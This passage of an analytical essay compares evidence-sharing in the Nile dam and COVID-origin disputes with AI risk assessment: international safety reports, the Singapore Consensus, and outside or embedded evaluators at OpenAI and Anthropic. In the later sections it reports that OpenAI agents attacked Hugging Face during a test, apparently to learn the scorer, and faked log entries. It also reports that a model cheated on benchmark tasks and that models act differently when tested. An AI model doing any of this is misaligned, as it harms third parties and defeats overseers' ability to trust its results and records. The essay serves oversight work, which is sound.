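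The Nile assessment was about the future, but it too could hurt the party that held the data. Ethiopia would cause any shortage and Egypt would suffer from it, so a finding of serious harm would have strengthened Egypt's demand for slower filling or guaranteed releases. This gave Ethiopia little reason to hurry the studies. It had more reason to study dam safety, because it needed to know about a weak foundation before anyone else did.

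### What the assessors could do about it

Ethiopia lost little by withholding documents. It funded the dam mostly from domestic sources, so foreign lenders had little power to insist on better studies, and construction continued during the dispute, leaving less of the dam to redesign each year. China lost more, because its refusals kept the laboratory hypothesis in contention and gave other governments a reason to doubt the findings that favored it. If no laboratory accident took place, China gave up a lot to keep its records closed. Still, WHO could not compel China to hand them over or punish it for refusing.

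The Nile panel gave up its best means of pressure when it agreed to confidentiality. It had listed exactly what was missing, but the public could not read the list for almost a year, and the panel's members stayed largely silent while the governments misused their work. WHO's advisers published their unmet requests and named the governments concerned. Publishing them did not get the records released, but it made it harder to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that nothing had happened.

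Investigators in Wuhan found it hard to have both access and independence. The 2021 team got into the city by sharing authorship with Chinese scientists, and its report gave the laboratories the benefit of the doubt. The later group could write what it liked but had to work mostly from published papers. It used some evidence that China did not control, such as a virus from bats in Laos that is 96.8% identical to the one that causes COVID-19. The Laos virus is a closer match than any known virus from Chinese bats, but still too distant to be the direct source.

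Delay also did lasting damage to the investigation in Wuhan. Many of the market's animals had probably gone by the time officials took samples, and nobody can now test the animals that were on sale there in December 2019. Egypt and Sudan, by contrast, can still measure the Blue Nile in the next drought, whether or not Ethiopia shares its plans. In August 2021 the international members of the joint team said in *Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (Koopmans, Daszak and colleagues, 2021) that the process had stalled after its first step, and warned that time was running out for key studies.

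## Reports on AI risk written from public evidence

WHO's advisers worked mostly from published papers because China kept its records closed. The experts behind the two main international reports on AI risk also work from published research, but by design. One is the International AI Safety Report, which 29 governments back. The other comes from a 40-member United Nations panel, which published a preliminary version in July 2026. Neither group can require companies to hand over unpublished tests, so both depend on what frontier AI developers have made public.

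### Two groups of experts

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI at Bletchley Park. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reports that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm. Stephen Clare, later a lead writer of the Safety Report, recalls that governments at the time disagreed about what the technology could do.

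The UK government commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report that would give a common account of AI risk. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Bengio's research institute, Mila.

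According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser for the second edition of February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed. In the full text, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) specify that the nominees gave only technical feedback and that the writers had full discretion over the content. The project isn't entirely separate from government, since Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila and the British Crown owns the copyright.

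Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also commented on the draft, but none of China's leading developers did. China was represented by its nominee and two senior advisers from Tsinghua University.

The UN panel is newer, and governments have more say over who sits on it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel now has two American and two Chinese members. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs.

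| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the experts** | Britain commissioned the chair; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| **Who approves the text** | The writers, under the chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| **What evidence they use** | Existing research | Existing research, excluding military uses |
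| **Subject** | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| **United States** | Took part in 2025 but did not back the 2026 edition | Let the founding resolution pass in 2025; voted against the members in 2026 |
| **China** | Nominated an adviser | Voted for the members |

In 2024 Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed several complementary assessments of AI instead of a single one, and something like this has since happened. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report no longer covers subjects such as privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

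The two reports are less independent than they appear in the table. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims. A sceptical government therefore has reason to count any agreement between them as little more than one opinion.

### How Washington and Beijing responded

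The General Assembly set up the UN panel on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United States could easily have demanded one. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the United States asked the Assembly for a recorded vote on the list of panel members and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, alongside Russia and China.

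The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate during the debate. The Inquirer quotes an American official who said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and who complained that the selection had not been transparent. The Secretary-General said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 seats.

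The panel had not yet met or published any findings, so this dispute was not about evidence. In Clark and colleagues' terms, the US government rejected the panel's legitimacy before it could judge whether the panel's work was credible.

The United States also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, although its Department of Commerce had appeared in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed this and said that American officials had commented on drafts. The department did not answer a request for comment. It is unclear whether the officials objected to something in the text or were withdrawing from international projects, as the United States did in other fields that winter. American scientists still worked on both reports, and American companies reviewed the Safety Report.

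China supported both projects, but its support committed it to very little. In the February debate, its representative asked the UN panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries with less AI expertise) as a "core issue". The Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries together with China, welcomed the list of members. Xu, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, presents China as a contributor to the Safety Report and notes that the report highlights a Chinese framework for AI safety. Voting for a list of experts doesn't show how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is. Neither project asked China to disclose any data, and the UN panel is not allowed to look at military AI.

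The leading country in a race has more reason than its followers to distrust an outside assessor. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. It also reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters. Any rule based on the panel's findings would therefore apply mostly to American companies. That may explain part of the American objection, though the Trump administration was also leaving international bodies in areas where the United States had no such lead to protect.

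### What the experts could not see

The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems. Although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Several leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves, and nobody outside checks it in a standard way. The panel concludes that without independent testing like that for drugs and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

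The disclosure argument is of limited use here because an outsider who sees five published results usually can't tell whether the developer ran five tests or fifteen.

Access to every company's private data would help answer some open questions about AI risk, but not others. The International AI Safety Report warns that AI models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use, so a company's own tests could miss a dangerous capability before release. The UN panel also lists questions that nobody can yet answer with confidence, such as how much easier AI makes it for terrorists to cause a pandemic.

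### The evidence dilemma

Both groups use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice this leaves to governments. Bengio and colleagues explain that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel gives more weight to the danger of waiting, because the evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

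How long it makes sense to wait depends on how much harm a late rule can still prevent. Suppose strict rules would cost 10, and a new kind of AI has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100. Rules adopted now would prevent the whole loss. In a year everyone will know whether the danger is real, but by then the systems will be in wide use and the same rules would prevent only half the loss.

Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs 60 if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. If the chance that it is real is 20%, waiting costs 12 on average, so the government should act now. If late rules could still prevent three-quarters of the loss, waiting would cost only 7 on average and would be the better choice. The two options have the same average cost if late rules prevent 60% of the loss.

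Two rivals can therefore accept the same 20% estimate and still disagree about whether to act, because one expects to be able to catch up later. That expectation is least plausible for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and their developers can't recall them.

Rivals may also disagree about whether danger or safety has to be proved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews two opposing proposals. Luca Righetti wants researchers to design tests whose results would convince policymakers that a system is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that their systems are safe. While the evidence is thin, development continues under Righetti's approach but stops under Miotti and Wasil's. Stopping would give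 companies a strong reason to disclose reassuring data, because they could not continue development if they withheld it.

The experiments on thresholds suggest that rivals could more easily act on a single agreed danger point. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel supplies one, since both avoid recommending policy. Proposals from elsewhere differ widely. Scholefield and colleagues found that most draft treaties would begin to regulate AI models once the computing used to train them passes a set amount, but the suggested amounts run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Those figures mark where oversight should start, which is easier to choose than the point where disaster becomes likely.

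### Overtaken within two months

Published research describes systems that already exist, and reviewing it takes months. In February 2026 the Safety Report stated that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. In January it put an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Safety Report's half-hour, because completing a task half the time is a looser standard than completing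 it reliably. But the task length METR measured at least tripled between January and May. If reliable performance improved at the same rate, the half-hour would have become at least an hour and a half.

Mythos Preview was also much better at finding security flaws in software. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A minister who relied on the February report would have known that criminals were using AI to help carry out cyberattacks, but not that models had just become much more capable.

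The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of between three and eight. Ozone assessors could publish every few years because the chemistry of the stratosphere stayed the same between reports. The Safety Report had two short updates between its first and second editions, and the UN panel plans briefs on particular subjects between its annual reports. Updates shorten the delay in writing up public evidence, but not the time a company spends testing a model before announcing it.

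### The Singapore Consensus

Rivals who can't agree on how great a danger is may still agree on what to find out about it. In May 2026, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries for two days. The meeting produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an update of a 2025 document. Its drafters sent participants a draft and revised it over several rounds until it reflected broad agreement.

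Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed, as did employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Chinese companies had no such role in reviewing the Safety Report. Officials or staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues identify "areas of mutual interest", where companies or countries can cooperate without losing much competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share information about aviation safety while competing for the same customers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues suggest that AI developers could also share risk thresholds, some evaluation methods and some ways of verifying promises. They also call for secure facilities where outsiders could examine a system, and for hardware that would let a company or state prove it is keeping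 a commitment without revealing its secrets.

Signing a list like this is easier than carrying it out. An engineer from Huawei and one from OpenAI can agree that research is needed on detecting AI models that hide their abilities without either employer giving anything up. The consensus leaves out sensitive intellectual property, which, as in the test-ban talks, may contain much of the most useful evidence about a danger. Still, research on verification could make disclosure less harmful to rivals, which was the condition most likely to fail when they hold the data.

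### Who has used the reports

The most visible users of the Safety Report so far are people writing other assessments. The UN panel cites it repeatedly. The Singapore Consensus took its structure from the 2025 edition and drew many of its research proposals from the series. Singapore's government organised the meeting behind the Consensus to steer public and private money towards safety research, so this is also the clearest example of a government using the report.

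Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute also discussed the 2026 edition at a session in February, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Discussing the report at a summit falls short of deciding to restrain a company or a national programme.

Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on those test results, and the Safety Report described their decisions afterwards. The report might have influenced them indirectly, by making the danger harder to ignore, but the order of events offers no clear evidence that it did.

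It is still early to judge the UN panel. When its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, the Secretary-General told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Governments heard the findings in Geneva the following week. The first full report is due in 2027, and that year's meeting in New York is supposed to produce "common understandings" among governments on priorities for governing AI (United Nations, 2026). The Assembly may then decide whether the panel continues, so governments can close it down even though they cannot edit its reports.

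### Whether governments should approve the text

Both groups chose to write without the line-by-line approval that governments give to climate summaries, which made them faster. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published in July, while governments on the climate panel have gone longer than that without agreeing on a timetable.

It also protected the content. A government that wanted to shield its companies would have had good reason to delete the sentence about developer goodwill, just as Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete the reference to phasing out fossil fuels. If approval had required consensus, the United States could have blocked the UN panel's entire report.

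The drawback of the Safety Report is that no government has agreed to its findings. When Saudi Arabia approved a summary that called human influence on the climate "unequivocal", other governments learned something about the Saudi position. But the US government can't learn how dangerous the Chinese government thinks AI is from the advice of a Chinese nominee on the Safety Report. In the race-or-restrain example, each state's choice depends on whether it expects the other to hold back, and a report that neither government has accepted does little to help it predict that.

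The UN panel's members describe their report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point. A reader therefore can't tell whether its American or Chinese members disagree with a particular finding. Governments that have no say over a report's wording also have more reason to contest who writes it. Ukraine abstained in February because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. Britain, which supported the panel, urged the members to publish rules for handling evidence and settling disagreements.

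Letting governments approve the text would probably not have won over the United States, which objected to the UN having any role and left the climate panel even though it had a say over every line there. For AI, writing without approval looks like the better choice because a delay of a few months can make a finding obsolete. Governments could recover some of what they lose without approval by stating, after publication, which findings they accept. This would show rivals where each of them stood without giving any government the chance to delete a sentence.

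## Evaluators with access to AI companies' data

The experts behind the two main AI reports relied on what companies had published. Other outsiders have tested unreleased models, read internal records and, since the autumn of 2026, begun to work inside the companies. They have learned things that no published paper contained, but have nearly always needed a company's permission. There is no clear case in which a finding about one AI company led a rival to hold back.

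### What each level of access can show

A thorough evaluator would like to see the model itself, logs of what it does inside the company, details of its training, and data on how customers use it. Companies usually grant only some of this, and each further level supports a stronger conclusion:

| What the evaluator gets | What it can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The released model with its usual filters | What an ordinary user can get it to do | What it would do for someone who got past the filters |
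| The model without filters, or a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests | Roughly how dangerous it would be if the safeguards failed | Whether it acts differently when it recognises a test |
| Its written reasoning, and earlier versions from training | Signs that it recognises tests, and when a behaviour first appeared | What it has done in real use |
| Logs, training records and usage data | What it has done, how often and perhaps why | Whether the records are complete |
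| Staff, code and monitoring systems | Whether the company's safeguards work as it claims | What the company itself has missed |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), at least one outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-5 could switch off the filters and use a version that doesn't refuse. Some testers also saw early versions of the model. None had continuous access for more than three weeks.

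Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thinks testing a finished model comes too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do damage inside a company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo is one of the evaluators asking for access, so it has an interest in this argument.

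Simple arithmetic supports it, though. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 sessions. An evaluator who runs 300 test sessions has a 97% chance of never seeing it. Those 300 clean tests would show only that the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than 1% of sessions like the ones tested. If the company's staff run a million sessions a month, their logs will contain about 100 cases.

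Companies have several reasons to keep such records to themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Usage logs also contain customers' private conversations. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* points out that even test results may lead a competitor to research it would not otherwise have thought promising.

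Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators' staff working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder to compare two rivals' files, as a shared assessment of them ideally would.

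### Tests by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Both examined GPT-5 for its usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary.

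OpenAI reported that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also received more than a dozen reports from the British institute on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These findings clearly led to action, but they were also the easiest kind to act on, since the repairs took little effort and an attack would have hurt OpenAI as well as its customers. Similarly, Ethiopia cooperated most on the safety of its dam's foundations.

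In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A wider network of institutes, mostly from allied countries, has also run joint exercises. The first used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, and no company had to give the testers access to its internal data. The network wanted to find out whether testers in different countries would get comparable results, so it focused more on methods than on the dangers of any one model.

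*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* recommends much the same division. The institutes should freely share testing standards and tools with the network, and decide case by case whether to share detailed results after a model's release. By default they should not share results or access before release, except perhaps with a trusted ally. This sensibly protects the companies, but it also means that a rival state would get the most useful information last, if at all. China is not in the network, and American and Chinese testers have examined each other's models separately.

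### Two companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models without a third party. Each company ran its own safety tests, with some filters relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

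Competitors have a reason to look hard for each other's faults, which is why the ozone panels used engineers from rival firms. They also have a reason to choose tests their own products pass. Publishing both sets of results partly addressed this, since readers could see how each company's models did on the other's tests. But neither company handed over training records or unreleased models, and neither promised to act on what the other found. The exchange also depended on goodwill, which was already limited. In late July Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though it still allowed safety testing.

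### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two employees of the nonprofit METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate the agents' behaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. The agreement excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how extensive the security breach was, whether the company's repairs were adequate, and how training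 had produced the behaviour.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. In all, they saw about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

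The evaluators could check part of what they received. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Few assessors in the historical cases could test a rival's disclosure this well. But OpenAI also supplied the messages, so the check would not have revealed an agent missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

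Some of the agents under investigation had also experimented with falsifying the records, a problem that Soviet emissions data and Wuhan hospital files did not have. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. These were all small and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that other tampering had succeeded. So even if the holder of the data hid nothing, it might not have had an accurate record to share.

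The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another model whose agents had used the message board. The agents they used made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

METR published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers both. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It allowed METR to publish 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than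 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction. An evaluator that relies on invitations has a reason to avoid offending companies, even when it takes no payment from them.

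It is hard to identify anything OpenAI changed because of the investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits METR and Redwood with informing the company's analysis, and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, with helping to identify changes to its technology and procedures. Axios reported on 18 August, eight days before METR's report came out, that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI had by then seen two private versions of METR's report. According to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, both largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards. The attack itself was probably reason enough for OpenAI to pause training and strengthen its safeguards.

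METR has since begun to investigate Anthropic's incidents as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in future incidents and study their training data, neither of which it could do at OpenAI.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

Better access would not have settled an earlier disagreement about GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the tasks on which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

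An invented example shows why scoring can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the horizon is shorter than 50 hours. If METR leaves out the tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the horizon is longer than 50 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer still.

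Each of these rules can be defended. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking may care more about what the model can achieve by any means. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the others if it had tried honestly. An evaluator with complete logs can find where the model cheated but can't tell from them what it would have done otherwise. The two larger figures are also far above the roughly 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure reliably.

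If two rivals had promised to pause at a horizon of 100 hours, one could cite the largest figure and the other the smallest. An agreed trigger would have to specify the scoring rule as well as the number. The seismologists of 1959 had a similar dispute over which readings to leave out. Results also depend on test conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots answering a question, and such a test can miss what a model could do with tools and more time.

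### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, before deciding what the evaluators could see or how they would report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

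OpenAI named its first assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
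| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

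(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.)

Some evaluations go much further than testing a finished model for three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control and that models have not tried to undermine it in internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by its own team. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models where their work requires it.

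The assessors still have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope of METR's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right based on the published terms.

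Access to staff matters because an outsider often doesn't know which file to ask for. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account, but employees who have heard it may still be slower to tell an assessor what they know.

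### Who pays and who can publish

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it could still lose Anthropic's business.

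Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Such work may be a good way to make models safer, but it gives a rival little reason to trust the result.

Publication terms have been harder to settle. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic disputed part of this, saying that evaluators it already knew controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved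 the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is clearly right for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. But delaying the publication of evidence that a whole training method is dangerous could leave other companies using it without knowing the danger.

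Apollo negotiated some useful protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

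The right to report a refusal matters because, in the disclosure argument, a company's silence is revealing only when others know that it has the data. An assessor with this right can tell readers that a company has a test result and declined to release it. Like the WHO advisers' list of records that China had not provided, such a report may not get the evidence released, but readers will know what is missing.

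### Protecting the company that shares

The aviation industry has found ways to collect embarrassing data without exposing the people who provide it. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake there weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

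The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with the FAA paying for it. NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, remove identifying details, and add the account to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except when they involve accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

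A neutral body could take reports from AI companies' employees in the same way. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than it is for flight crews, because only a few companies build frontier AI and a description of a new model's behaviour could easily identify its maker, whereas thousands of crews might have had a particular near miss. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

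American airlines pool more detailed data than the CFC makers, which gave the accountants who pooled their figures only production numbers. Since 2007 the airlines have contributed flight records and staff reports to a programme that MITRE, a nonprofit, runs with the FAA. MITRE can look in these records for the causes of safety problems. An airline can compare its rate of, say, unsafe approaches with the group's average, but it can't look up a competitor's rate. Airlines and the FAA jointly oversee what MITRE studies, and the FAA does not use the data for punishment.

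Airlines give up little by sharing safety data. A record of a bad landing doesn't help a competitor win customers, and airlines have reason to help prevent each other's crashes because a crash at one frightens passengers at all of them. AI companies may have more to lose, since a competitor could learn from a log of an AI agent breaking into a computer not only that the agent is dangerous but also how to train one with the same skill.

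Another design leaves the data where they are:

1. The company calculates a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and gives it to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator brings its tests to a sealed computer on the company's premises and runs them there.
3. Only agreed results leave the building.
4. When the company releases the model, the evaluator calculates the fingerprint again to check that it is the one it tested.

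This protects the model from the evaluator. It also protects the tests from the company if neither side can copy files from the computer. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a related arrangement in which companies give their private tests to an outside body, which would run them on many companies' models and share the results without revealing the tests.

However, a result alone can mislead. If the evaluator of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken only the share of tasks that the automatic scorer accepted out of the company, nobody outside would have learned that the model was cheating. Evaluators therefore also need to share some account of how the model got its results, which is the part most likely to contain secrets.

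### Antitrust and audit laws

American antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay new models might look like one. Exchanging sensitive information is also risky. Until regulators withdrew it in 2023, official guidance written for healthcare but also followed by other industries treated some exchanges as safe if a third party ran them, the data were at least three months old, and at least five companies took part, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. AI companies would have struggled to meet these conditions because there are barely five at the frontier and a model may be out of date in three months. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and probably specified "lawful" because of these antitrust risks.

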